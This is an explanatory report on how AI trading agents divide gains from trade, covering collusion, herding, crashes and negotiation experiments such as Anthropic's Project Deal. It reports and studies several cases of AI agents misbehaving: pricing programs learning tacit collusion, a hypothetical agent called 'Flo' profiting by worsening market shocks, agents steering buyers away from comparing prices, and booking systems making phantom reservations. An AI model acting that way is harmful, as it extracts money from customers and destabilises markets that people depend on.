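# Would AI agents that trade with one another cooperate or extract value? Predictions, simulations and the record of automated markets

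## What cooperating and extracting value mean in a market

A trading agent is software that decides for itself what to buy, sell or offer, and at what price. Such programs have long done much of the trading on stock exchanges, and retailers use them to set prices. In the past few years, developers have also begun building them from large language models, the technology behind chatbots, so that they can read the news before buying a share or haggle over a purchase on a person's behalf. As these agents spread, they will increasingly deal with each other, and observers disagree about whether people will benefit. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as cooperation. A buyer and a seller who agree on a price are cooperating, and so are two shopkeepers who agree to keep their prices high, but the customer benefits only in the first case.

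### Three kinds of trading agent

A rule-based agent follows a strategy that people wrote. The strategy may be as simple as buying shares that have recently risen. *Trading and Electronic Markets* (Harris, 2015), a guide for investment professionals, describes more elaborate programs that brokers use to fill large orders. These programs split an order into pieces and send them to several exchanges over time so that other traders don't notice a big buyer.

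A learning agent finds its strategy by trial and error, usually through reinforcement learning. It tries an action, receives a score (most often its profit) and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Its developers choose what the score measures, but they may not know in advance what strategy the agent will learn.

In a language-model agent, a large language model makes the trading decision, and it reads text as well as market data. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies on such agents and related tools. It describes a loop in which the agent takes in market information, stores its experiences, reasons about what to do, places a trade and learns from the result. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) distinguishes these agents from older automated trading by their adaptability and grasp of context, both of which come from processing ordinary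 language.

The boundaries between these kinds of trader are blurry. Harris noted in 2015 that electronic traders often train their systems with machine learning. One market can also contain all three kinds. The simulated market in *FinEvo* (2026) has traders that follow fixed technical rules, three that use reinforcement learning and four that run on language models.

### Dividing the gains from one sale

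Suppose a seller values her bicycle at $40, meaning that she would rather keep it than take less, and a buyer values it at $80. If they trade, their total gain, called the surplus, is the buyer's value minus the seller's, or $40. At a price of *p* dollars, the seller gains *p* − 40 and the buyer gains 80 − *p*.

| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at $45 | $5 | $35 | $40 |
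| Sale at $65 | $25 | $15 | $40 |
| No deal | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The price determines how the two people divide the $40 gain, but it doesn't change the total. Any price between $40 and $80 leaves both better off than no deal. Economists have proposed principles for choosing among these prices. The best known, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is to choose the price at which the product of the two gains is largest. Here that price is $60, which splits the gain evenly.

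Real bargainers don't have to accept Nash's answer. If the seller holds out for $70 and the buyer refuses to go above $50, they make no trade and lose the $40 they could have shared. Neither knows the other's limit, and each has a reason to misstate their own, since a buyer who admits to valuing the bicycle at $80 will probably pay close to $80. If both bluff, they can miss a trade that would have helped them both.

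### Adding a second seller

Now suppose a second seller offers an identical bicycle, which she values at $45. The buyer wants only one. If each seller cares only about making this sale, they undercut each other until the second drops out at $45. The first sells at about that price and gains about $5, while the buyer gains about $35. This outcome is the competitive benchmark, meaning the prices and profits that would result if each agent pursued only its own immediate profit.

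The sellers could earn more by agreeing not to compete. Suppose the second stays out of the way while the first asks $75 and pays her $10 afterwards. The buyer still buys, because $75 is less than $80, but he now gains $5 instead of $35. The first seller keeps $25 and the second gets $10. The surplus is still $40, but $30 of it has moved from the buyer to the sellers. That $30 is extraction, which means profit gained by making someone else worse off than under fair competition, without adding to the surplus. The term doesn't fit well in the earlier example, where a lone seller got $65 from a lone buyer. She bargained hard, but there was no rival's price to show how much he would have gained under competition.

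Keeping the price high often destroys some of the surplus too. With a second buyer, who values a bicycle at $60, both bicycles sell under competition at some price between $45 and $60, and the total surplus is $55 (the buyers' $140 less the sellers' $85). If the sellers insist on $75, the second buyer won't buy, so only one bicycle sells and the surplus is at most $40.

Economists call this collusion, which means that rivals keep profits above the competitive level, with or without an agreement. It is explicit if the rivals communicate and tacit if they do not. Collusion is fragile because a rival may earn more by undercutting the others. In the one-buyer case, the second seller has been promised $10, but she could make $29 by offering her own bicycle at $74. Rivals who meet only once have little reason to resist that temptation, but when they meet every day, a price cut today may start a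 price war tomorrow.

Cooperation between the two sides of a trade therefore creates value, while cooperation between rivals on the same side takes it from the other side. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction in classifying what can go wrong among AI systems. Agents with different goals that fail to cooperate are in conflict, as when the bicycle goes unsold. Agents that cooperate where people do not want them to are colluding, and the paper treats markets as the standard case of this, because there "efficiency results from competition, not cooperation". Making an agent more cooperative in general is therefore not obviously an improvement, because a seller's willingness to compromise helps when it deals with a customer but may cost the customer money when it deals with a competing seller.

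The definition leaves out intent because it is hard to say what a simple pricing program intends, and a learning agent may learn to collude because it is profitable, even if its developers never intended it.

### The parts of an exchange

Shares change hands on exchanges, where buyer and seller seldom meet. Most exchanges run on an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that are waiting for someone to accept them. Hasbrouck (2024), in *Securities Trading*, a set of teaching notes from New York University, uses this one:

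| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $50.12 | 1,000 |
| Sell | $50.11 | 500 |
| Sell | $50.10 | 400 |
| Buy | $50.05 | 1,000 |
| Buy | $50.04 | 500 |
| Buy | $50.03 | 400 |

The bid is the highest price that anyone is offering to pay, here $50.05. The ask is the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell, here $50.10. The five-cent difference is called the spread, and somebody who bought one share and immediately sold it would lose that amount. A market maker stands ready to buy at the bid and sell at the ask, and earns the spread. In return, other traders can trade now instead of waiting for a counterparty to appear, so the spread is not extraction merely because somebody profits from it.

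A large order uses up more than the best offer. A trader who buys 1,500 shares at once gets 400 at $50.10, 500 at $50.11 and 600 at $50.12, which leaves the ask two cents higher. That rise is the order's price impact. Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price, and this book has little of it.

A share's fundamental value is what it is worth given the income it will pay. Nobody can observe this value directly, so informed traders study companies to estimate it, and they profit when the price is wrong. But they need someone to trade with, and Black (1986) explained in *Noise* why finding that person is a problem. A trader who knows something about a company will realise that only another trader who thinks he knows something will take the other side. One of them must be mistaken, and if the mistaken one realises this and declines, there is no trade.

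Noise traders are traders whose orders carry no information about the asset's value, either because they mistake rumour for knowledge or because they like trading. As a group they usually lose money to informed traders. Their frequent trading makes the market liquid, but it also pushes prices away from value. Black argued that the further a price moves from value, the more aggressively informed traders bet on its return. He still thought prices were only loosely tied to value, and guessed that in almost all markets, almost all of the time, they are between half of value and twice value.

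Harris infers that well-informed traders cannot profit from trading with one another. When they do profit, people who never traded with them pay part of the cost, because market makers who lose to informed traders widen the spread for everybody. If capable AI agents replaced all the noise traders, they would have nobody left to profit from, and by Black's reasoning trading in individual shares would dwindle.

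### Where one trader's gain is another's loss

The bicycle sale is positive-sum, since both parties can end up better off. Short-term speculation in shares works differently. Suppose two investors each own half of the market, and the market returns 5% in a year. If one earns 8%, the other must have earned 2%. The economist William Sharpe set out this arithmetic in 1991. Harris states as a rule that investing is a zero-sum game when performance is measured against the market index, and a negative-sum game once traders have paid their costs. Both investors in the example made money, and only their gains and losses relative to the market cancel out.

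Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, accepts the arithmetic for a fixed set of securities over a single period, but argues that real markets don't meet that condition because companies issue new shares and buy back old ones. Funds that track the market must then trade to keep up, and may get worse prices than investors who choose their shares. Pedersen works for a firm that manages money actively, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but his wider point doesn't depend on whether active investors beat passive ones. Companies raise capital by selling new shares. If every investor bought a slice of every new issue without evaluating it, almost anyone could take a company public at any price, until enough of these companies went bankrupt to frighten investors away from good ones too. Trading that is zero-sum for speculators can still help other people by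 making prices informative.

People also trade for reasons other than profit. Hasbrouck gives the example of a farmer who will harvest wheat in three months and sells wheat futures, contracts that fix the price today. If the price of wheat then rises, she loses on the contract exactly what the buyer gains, but she still got what she wanted, which was to stop worrying about the price. The trade is zero-sum in money, but it looks more like the bicycle example if we count what the two parties care about.

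Pure speculators have no such second benefit to share. If a group of them coordinates, whatever it earns above the market return must come from traders outside the group.

### Crashes that nobody intends

Prices can collapse even when no agent is colluding or trying to exploit another. Suppose someone who needs cash sells 1,000 shares into the order book above. The sale uses up the best offer to buy, and the bid falls to $50.04. To limit its owner's losses, a second agent is set to sell 500 shares if the bid drops below $50.05. It sells, and the bid falls to $50.03. A third agent, set to sell 400 shares if the bid drops below $50.04, then sells too, which leaves no offers to buy at any price.

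The original seller caused one cent of that fall. The rest came from a feedback loop, in which a price move causes trades that push the price further in the same direction. Each rule was prudent for its owner, but together the rules caused harm. A market maker might halt the slide by posting new offers to buy, or might withdraw for fear that the sellers know something it doesn't.

Hammond and colleagues list feedback loops among the risk factors that are largely independent of the agents' goals. They cite a harmless case from 2011, in which two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept responding to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. In stock markets, feedback loops often involve buying recent winners and selling recent losers. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, observe that this strategy can exaggerate price movements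 but may be rational if the market takes time to absorb news.

### Copying and thinking alike

Agents may all sell at once because they copy each other or because they think alike. Herding means copying other traders' actions instead of relying on one's own information. Bikhchandani and Sharma imagine 100 investors, of whom 20 privately think an investment is worthwhile and 80 do not. If they pooled their views, they would stay out. But if a few of the optimists go first, some pessimists take this as evidence that the investment is good and follow. Their purchases persuade others, and most of the 100 may end up in an investment that most of them had judged to be bad.

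Investors can copy one another into a bad choice even when each of them reasons well. Suppose an investment is equally likely to succeed or fail, and each investor has a private hint that is right somewhat more than half the time. They decide in turn, and each sees the earlier choices but not the hints behind them. The first follows her hint. If the second makes the same choice, those two choices are better evidence for the third than his own hint, so he goes along even when his hint points the other way. His choice then reveals nothing about his hint, so the fourth investor is in the same position as he was, and so is everyone after. When each hint is right 55% of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong choice with probability 0.434, which is barely better than the 0.45 for one investor acting alone. The model assumes that latecomers pay the same price as the first investor. In a share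 market early purchases raise the price, so Bikhchandani and Sharma do not consider the simple version adequate for shares.

Correlated strategies are similar reactions to the same input by agents that need not observe each other. If interest rates jump, for example, many investors will want fewer shares and will sell at the same time, whether or not they see others selling. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding" and regard it as efficient. That seems right when investors respond sensibly to real news, but language-model agents, many of which may run on the same underlying model, could share a misreading of the news as easily as a correct reading. Correlation can also make it hard to trade at all, because every sale needs a buyer and, as Hasbrouck points out, traders with identical goals, risks and beliefs would all want to trade in the same direction at any given price.

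Trading records alone rarely show whether agents herded or followed correlated strategies. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) criticised earlier empirical work for labelling clusters of trades as herding when a public announcement could have produced the same clusters. The distinction still matters for preventing a crash. Hiding agents' orders from one another would interrupt herding, since agents would have nothing to copy, but it would not affect correlated strategies.

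## Three predictions and the strongest case for each

People who write about trading agents tend to make one of three predictions. Some expect the agents to find and complete deals that people now miss. Others expect capable agents to take money from weaker ones or from customers. A third group, which includes officials at the Bank of England, worries more about how similar the agents are than about their goals.

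### Cheaper deals, and more of them

The optimists start from an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he asked what happens when one person's activity harms a neighbour. His main example was cattle that stray onto a farmer's crops, but the same reasoning applies to a noisy bar. Suppose the bar earns an extra $60 a night by playing music late, and its only neighbour would pay $100 a night for quiet. If the law lets her forbid the music, she will, because the bar can't offer her enough to change her mind. If the law lets the bar play, she can pay the owner $80 to stop, which leaves each of them $20 better off. The music stops in both cases, and the law affects only how much money each of them ends up with.

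This works only if the two can strike a deal cheaply. If negotiating and enforcing it would cost $50 a night, more than the $40 they stand to gain, the music continues. A deal is harder to reach with many neighbours. A hundred people who would each pay $1 for quiet value it at the same $100, but somebody has to find them, persuade them to contribute and deal with those who hope the others will pay. Economists call such expenses transaction costs. Coase thought they were often large enough to prevent a bargain, and much of his article is about what the law should do then.

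Language-model agents might cut these costs greatly. An agent can compare offers, answer messages at night and draft a contract for very little money, so a bargain worth a few dollars becomes worth making. David Rothschild, Markus Mobius and colleagues at Microsoft Research apply the idea to shopping in *The Agentic Economy* (2025). They imagine an assistant agent for each consumer and a service agent for each business, and they expect the agents' biggest economic effect to come from easier communication between the two sides. Someone who now phones two plumbers could have an agent ask forty, and plumbers who know this will probably quote lower prices.

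Rothschild and colleagues make their prediction on the condition that any consumer's agent may deal with any business's agent. They call such interactions unrestricted, and they call interactions unscripted if the agents can discuss anything. Better language models make interactions unscripted, but only the structure and governance of the market can make them unrestricted. A few large platforms could keep much of the gain if they admit only their own agents.

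Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, is more ambitious. His essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) covers cases like the hundred neighbours. Each person's agent would know what its owner cares about and how much, and the agents would negotiate over noise, pollution or a new building and settle the compensation. At present a council or a regulator usually sets one rule for everybody, partly because consulting everybody costs too much. Krier thinks agents could replace some of those rules with bargains that fit what people want, within limits the law would still set.

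Some obstacles remain even when negotiation takes almost no effort. The neighbour, like the buyer of the bicycle, still has a reason to understate what she would pay. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own value, and neither can be sure that a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. This limit applies to AI agents too. Wealth also matters, since a neighbour who can afford only $30 can't buy quiet that costs more, however badly she sleeps.

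### What random traders can achieve

The optimists' best experimental evidence is much older than language models. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder compared business students with programs that chose prices at random and had no memory or ability to learn. Both traded in a double auction, where buyers and sellers call out prices and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask. Each buyer had a value for the good and each seller had a cost.

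Gode and Sunder tested two versions of a trader that chose prices at random. One could name any price in the permitted range, even at a loss. The other had a budget, so a buyer never bid more than the item was worth to it and a seller never asked less than its cost. The traders with budgets captured about 99% of the available surplus, roughly as much as the students did and much more than the traders without budgets.

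The budget rule explains part of this result, because it guarantees that every trade creates some surplus. The auction explains much of the rest. A buyer who values the good at $80 can bid up to $80, while one who values it at $50 can't bid more than $50, so the highest bid usually comes from someone who values the good highly. The same process favours sellers with low costs. Gode and Sunder concluded that the rules of a market can produce much of the efficiency that economists had credited to traders' reasoning. If so, trading agents needn't be fair-minded, or even competent, for people to realise most of the gains from trade.

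They also reported that prices moved towards the competitive level during each trading period. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten countered in *Zero is Not Enough* (1997) that this movement came from the particular values and costs in those markets. If ten sellers would each accept as little as $40 and five buyers would each pay up to $80, competition among the sellers should push the price down to about $40. But random traders don't respond to the excess of sellers. If an auctioneer compares one random bid with one random ask at a time, and splits the difference whenever the bid is higher, the average price is $60. All five buyers get the good, so trading produces the full $200 of surplus, but the sellers keep half of it.

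In Cliff and Bruten's own simulations, random traders missed the competitive price in markets like this one. Traders with a simple learning rule, which raised or lowered their profit margins in response to other traders' prices, came much closer. This supports the optimists' case, but these traders didn't look ahead. A more capable agent might keep its price high to avoid a price war.

### Agents that take more than they add

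Unequal ability is the simplest reason to expect extraction. In the bicycle sale, a seller's agent that can infer the buyer's $80 limit from his messages can hold out for $79. Hammond and colleagues list such differences in information among their risk factors and also discuss the power to make binding commitments. If a seller's agent can prove it will refuse anything under $75, the buyer must choose between a gain of $5 and no bicycle. If the buyer's agent has already bound itself to pay no more than $45, there is no sale and neither side gains.

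Hard bargaining becomes extraction when a seller's agent persuades the buyer not to check the prices of other available sellers. People with more money can probably buy better agents, so existing inequalities could grow.

A second reason is that owners usually judge a trading agent by its profit. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warns that an AI system will pursue whatever measure its developers reward, even if they chose it as a stand-in for something else. He points out that individual traders want returns, while the public wants a stable and efficient market.

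Developers could build more restrained agents, but investors might not fund them. Hall recalls racing other traders, early in his career, to react to new employment figures. Fast programs did this better, so investors moved capital to them, and people can no longer sensibly expect to beat them. Investors would likewise move money to an agent that earned more by exploiting others. Hall adds that profit-seeking agents that meet repeatedly often do best by holding back until a rival stops doing so, which means they could collude without any agreement.

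*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to how developers train AI. Four of the five authors work at Google DeepMind. The paper observes that developers train models on fixed collections of text, refine them against fixed measures of quality and test them on fixed sets of questions, none of which reacts to the model. It calls this approach solipsistic, after the philosophical idea that only one's own mind exists. Other agents may appear in the training data, but only as patterns to predict, not as parties who will change their behaviour in response to what the model does.

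The usual mathematical model of such training makes this assumption explicit. An agent that takes action *a* in situation *s* reaches situation *s′* with probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which doesn't depend on the agent's policy, π, its rule for choosing actions. After release, people and other programs observe the agent and adjust, so the probability becomes *P*<sub>π</sub>(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which depends on π. The agent's performance then differs from its performance on historical data.

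Suppose an agent learns from old records that a share's price tends to dip on Friday and recover on Monday. In those records, the agent's own purchases never moved the price. Once it starts buying every Friday, its orders shrink the dip, and rivals who notice begin buying on Thursday. Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of strategy self-undermining, because the harder an agent exploits a pattern, the faster others adapt and the pattern disappears.

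Even if adaptation puts an end to exploitation, it can leave everybody worse off. Trivedi and colleagues imagine three restaurant-booking systems in San Francisco in 2027 that make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices to match the apparent demand. Fully booked restaurants end the evening with empty tables, although every system has done what its owner asked.

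Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition may not solve this, even if customers can abandon agents that behave badly, because it rewards cooperation only when the parties meet repeatedly, recognise each other and can punish bad conduct before the damage builds up. An agent may instead deal with a stranger once, through an intermediary, under an identity that its owner can discard. Citing Coase, they add that markets need well-defined rights and manageable side effects as well as low transaction costs. Krier's proposal relies mostly on agents to lower those costs, and it still needs institutions to define the rights and manage the side effects.

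They also do not think a smarter agent could predict how everyone will respond. A rival that knows an agent is forecasting its bids has a reason to bid differently, and a large release of new agents creates situations that are not in any historical record.

The argument has a gap when applied to markets. One of the paper's main examples is pricing programs that adapted to each other during training and learned to collude, charging more than the competitive price. Training agents together is therefore not enough to protect customers. Trivedi and colleagues also want developers to design institutions such as bidding rules and reputation systems, which seems more important for trade.

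### Agents that are too alike

Agents could also cause a crash without being greedy or unequal. In a speech at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents which respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress (*Agents of change*, 2026). She thought the danger greater if the agents drift from their original objectives. She argued that regulators must ask not only whether each firm uses its models well, but also whether the financial system can observe and contain the agents' behaviour. Even a firm that tests its own agent thoroughly may not know what will happen when fifty other agents sell at the same moment.

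Hall's 2024 speech gives the most detailed version of this argument, as a thought experiment about future markets. He imagines "Val", a neural network that estimates what assets are worth and trades when the price differs from its estimate. Val outperforms human traders, so investors move their money to it and the humans leave. Prices then track fundamental value more closely, which Hall accepts is a real benefit. But once firms agree on the best design and their models can process all the available data, nobody has a financial reason to fund a different model. Human traders each see and understand only some of the information, and Hall thinks the resulting variety makes markets more resilient.

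Crowding into one strategy also encourages borrowing. Suppose a trade used to earn 4% a year but now earns 1% because so many agents make it. If we ignore interest, a fund can still earn 4% on its capital by borrowing enough to hold $4 of assets for every $1 of capital. A 10% fall in prices then costs the fund 40% of its capital instead of 10%, and it may have to sell at the same time as every other fund that made the same trade.

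Something similar has already happened with human traders. Hall entered the markets in the mid-1990s, when Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose founders included Nobel laureates, was very successful. Other firms were hiring mathematicians to pursue similar opportunities. Financial crises in Asia in 1997 and Russia in 1998 ended the boom. The fund almost collapsed, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue.

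Neural networks may add a danger of their own. Hall describes an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and an image classifier confidently labelled it a gibbon. He asks whether a tiny change in prices could likewise flip a trading agent from "buy" to "strong sell". Other agents can profit by trading against one agent's mistake, but if most of the market runs on similar networks, few may be left to do so.

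The weakest step is the claim that agents will converge. Hall calls it an intuition, and says models trained on different data or for different time horizons could be as diverse as human traders. He thinks AI might increase diversity at first. Agents that run on the same model won't necessarily make the same trades either. An agent that manages a pension for a 30-year-old may buy the shares that an agent with a strict weekly loss limit has to sell.

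The officials who give these warnings mostly describe a future risk. In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

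That month the Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of such agents in systemically important functions was still limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The article also cites a survey of financial firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which about 80% of respondents used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Breeden also said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though she thought this could change quickly.

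### Where the predictions overlap

Few of these writers commit themselves on surplus, prices and volatility all at once, so some entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| Prediction | Surplus | Prices | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents create and share gains | Rises, as more deals become worth making | Close to the competitive benchmark | No clear prediction |
| Agents extract | May rise or fall, but stronger agents take most of it | Worse for customers and weaker agents | Higher if some agents profit from instability |
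| Agents are too alike | Rises in calm periods, with heavy losses in a crisis | Close to fundamental value until a shock | Usually low, with sudden jumps |

All three predictions can be true at once. Easier negotiation could double the number of worthwhile deals while sellers' agents took nearly all the gain from each. Prices could be accurate for years and then collapse in an afternoon. The predictions also suit different markets. Coase's argument applies best to two parties who want different things, collusion is most likely where a few sellers meet repeatedly, and similarity among agents matters most on an exchange where thousands of them trade the same shares.

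Hall's second imaginary agent, "Flo", would both extract value and destabilise the market. Flo studies other traders instead of fundamental value. If it predicts that they will keep selling a share that is already cheap, it sells too, and pushes the price further from value. It might also learn that turbulent markets bring the largest profits, and so have a reason to make any shock worse. Unlike Val, which would damage the market by accident, Flo would do so for profit. To catch both, a regulator may need to look for similar agents like Val as well as for misconduct like Flo's.

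### What would settle the disagreement

Five questions separate the predictions, and each has an answer that evidence could supply.

- **Who gains when two agents bargain?** The optimists need ordinary people's agents to hold their own. If the side with the stronger model reliably gets the better price, cheap negotiation could leave many people with little of the surplus it creates.
- **Do rival sellers' agents collude?** Cliff and Bruten's simple learners moved towards competitive prices, while the pricing programs that Trivedi and colleagues cite moved away from them. It matters which of these resembles the agents that firms will actually use, and whether a new competitor can break up the collusion.
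- **Do similar agents steady prices or shake them?** Agents that share a good estimate of value will all buy when a share is too cheap, which supports the price. Agents that share a mistake will all push the price the wrong way.
- **Can rules change the result?** Gode and Sunder got very different outcomes from random traders by adding a budget rule. Capable agents may respond to a rule by looking for ways around it.
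- **Do simulations describe real markets?** Much of the evidence comes from artificial markets with a few agents and simple goods. Real agents face new competitors, changing laws and customers who can walk away, and any of these could weaken or reverse a result from the laboratory.

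## When agents bargain with each other, who gains?

In 2001, long before software could hold a conversation, Rajarshi Das and three colleagues at IBM put people and trading agents into the same double auction, the type of market that Gode and Sunder had studied. One of the two kinds of agent used an improved version of Cliff's learning rule. *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction* reports that the agents consistently earned more than the people did. This surprised the researchers, because auctions with only people or only agents had come close to capturing all the available surplus.

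Those agents could only name prices, but a language-model agent can also write an advertisement, ask about damage or say it can't afford the price, so it can bargain over almost anything. Researchers have now run many experiments with such agents as both buyers and sellers, and in one experiment they traded real belongings.

### The same bicycle at $65 and at $38

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let its Claude models buy and sell for them during a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system, and the employees couldn't intervene.

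The researchers ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees later exchanged the goods sold in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

People were assigned models at random, so those with nicer things to sell were no more likely to get the better one. The researchers could also compare the price of the same item in different markets. An Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling an item and paid $2.45 less when buying one. These differences are about 13% and 12% of the average price, which was about $20. But the agents chose their own trading partners, and Anthropic notes that the estimates may be too high if Opus was better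 at finding promising deals.

One employee was selling a broken folding bicycle. When Opus represented both sides, the seller's agent asked $75, the buyer's agent offered $55 and they settled on $65. When Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer, it got $38. The surplus was the same in both sales, so Haiku, the weaker agent, left the buyer $27 more of it. Even Opus could have asked for more, because the buyer's agent had already advertised that it could spend up to $100.

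Anthropic measured prices but didn't estimate the total surplus. The number of deals suggests that it was substantial, and 46% of the participants who answered said they would pay for such a service. But a deal doesn't always create value, and one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. This doesn't prove that Opus increased the total surplus, because a person who buys the only ruby on offer prevents someone else from buying it.

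The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. In a survey afterwards, participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. They saw the results of all four markets before choosing. Shoppers would normally see only one result, so they would have even less reason to suspect a problem. Perhaps the participants cared more about what they got than about a few dollars.

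Some participants had told their agents to bargain hard. Their items sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also set higher asking prices, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for that. Buyers who gave the same instruction didn't pay less. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Anthropic sells both models, so it has an interest in showing that the better one is worth having. Other research also suggests that stronger agents get better deals, though the gap may be smaller elsewhere. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more in retail negotiations than they would have if both sides' agents had been equally capable. Second-hand goods have no standard price, which may leave more room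 for a skilled haggler.

In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents to trade books for them. The researchers reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again mattered more than the instructions. After a five-minute chat with its owner, an agent could tell which of two books the owner would prefer 61% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. The agents' poor knowledge of their owners' preferences harmed the market more than poor trading did. It would also hamper the bargains between neighbours that Krier proposes.

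### How the stronger agent gets its price

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), most of them at Yale, had five models from 2025 negotiate over 600 products taken from Craigslist and Amazon. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The seller's agent posted a price first, and the two sides then had up to ten rounds to agree. The researchers had set each side's price limit, so they could calculate exactly how much surplus there was and who got it.

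For 400 of the products, the buyer's limit was above the seller's, so both could gain from a deal. The agents usually reached one, with average success rates from 86% to 98% depending on the model and its role. How they divided the surplus varied much more. The table applies some of the average shares to the bicycle from the start of this report, which the seller values at $40 and the buyer at $80.

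| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Seller's share of surplus | Price of the bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | o3 | 38% | $55 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 52% | $61 |
| o3 | o3 | 68% | $67 |
| o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | $75 |

OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its lowest acceptable price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. For the bicycle, that means asking about $122 instead of $80. It then lowered its price faster than any other seller. Buyers who resisted got a discount and buyers who gave in early paid more, so each paid close to the most they would accept, which economists call price discrimination.

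Gemini 2.5 Flash did the opposite when it was the buyer. In each round it gave up about two-thirds of the room it had left, and it ended negotiations sooner than the other models. Despite these concessions, it closed the fewest deals, and it got only 24% of the surplus.

An earlier competition seems to contradict this. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited people to write instructions for negotiating agents and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between them. According to Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, warmth was consistently associated with better outcomes, while aggressive agents sometimes won good terms but were more likely to reach no deal. The two results are compatible if deals fail because agents refuse to concede, since o3 started high but conceded quickly. The competition also suggests that instructions can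 matter when people work hard on them, whereas participants in Project Deal gave theirs in a chat that took less than ten minutes.

For the other 200 products, the seller's minimum price was above the buyer's maximum, so the right result was no deal. Suppose the seller's minimum is $40 and the buyer's maximum is $35. If the buyer's agent talks the seller's agent into $30, the buyer gains $5 and the seller loses $10, so the sale destroys $5 of value. Most models rarely made this mistake, but when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 agreed to such deals in 11.5% of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. Buyers' agents can also overpay. Stanford HAI gives the example of an agent that bought an iPhone for $900 when its owner had hoped to spend $500.

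### Equal agents, unequal shares

In the third row of the table, o3 bargained with itself and the seller still got 68%, which unequal ability can't explain. The seller's agent posted the first price, and o3 evidently gained more from that advantage than DeepSeek-V3 did.

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten newer models to see how going first affects bargaining. They usually paired each model with a copy of itself and told both agents to maximise their own gains. In one game, a buyer and a seller haggled over a single item using a fixed number of messages, the last of which could only accept or reject an offer. With two messages, the first agent makes an offer and the second can only accept or reject it, so a seller that goes first and knows the buyer's limit can ask for a price just below that limit.

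The agents behaved much like this when they knew each other's limits. GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of the surplus on average when they went first and 0.4% when they went second, with nothing else changed. Longer conversations made the division more even for most models. With six messages, GPT-5.1 sellers got 74.5% when they went first and 32.6% when they went second. Grok 4.7 was an exception, and its sellers still got 98.7% when they went first.

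Project Deal, which assigned models at random, shows that better models get better prices. But giving everyone the same model wouldn't make the shares equal, because an agent that wants as much as possible for its owner can also exploit moving first or knowing the other side's limit. Self-interest can't explain why some pairs split the surplus more evenly than others, since the agents in both tournaments had instructions to seek their own gain. To measure how much self-interest matters, researchers would have to give some agents a different goal, such as the largest total gain. Project Deal didn't do this, because its hard bargainers differed from the other agents only in manner.

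Developers can influence how hard an agent bargains. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small models to imitate a stronger one, which roughly doubled the share of the surplus they won but made them close fewer deals. When the researchers then trained them against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning, the models closed more deals but lost some of their gains on price.

### When hard bargaining adds to the surplus

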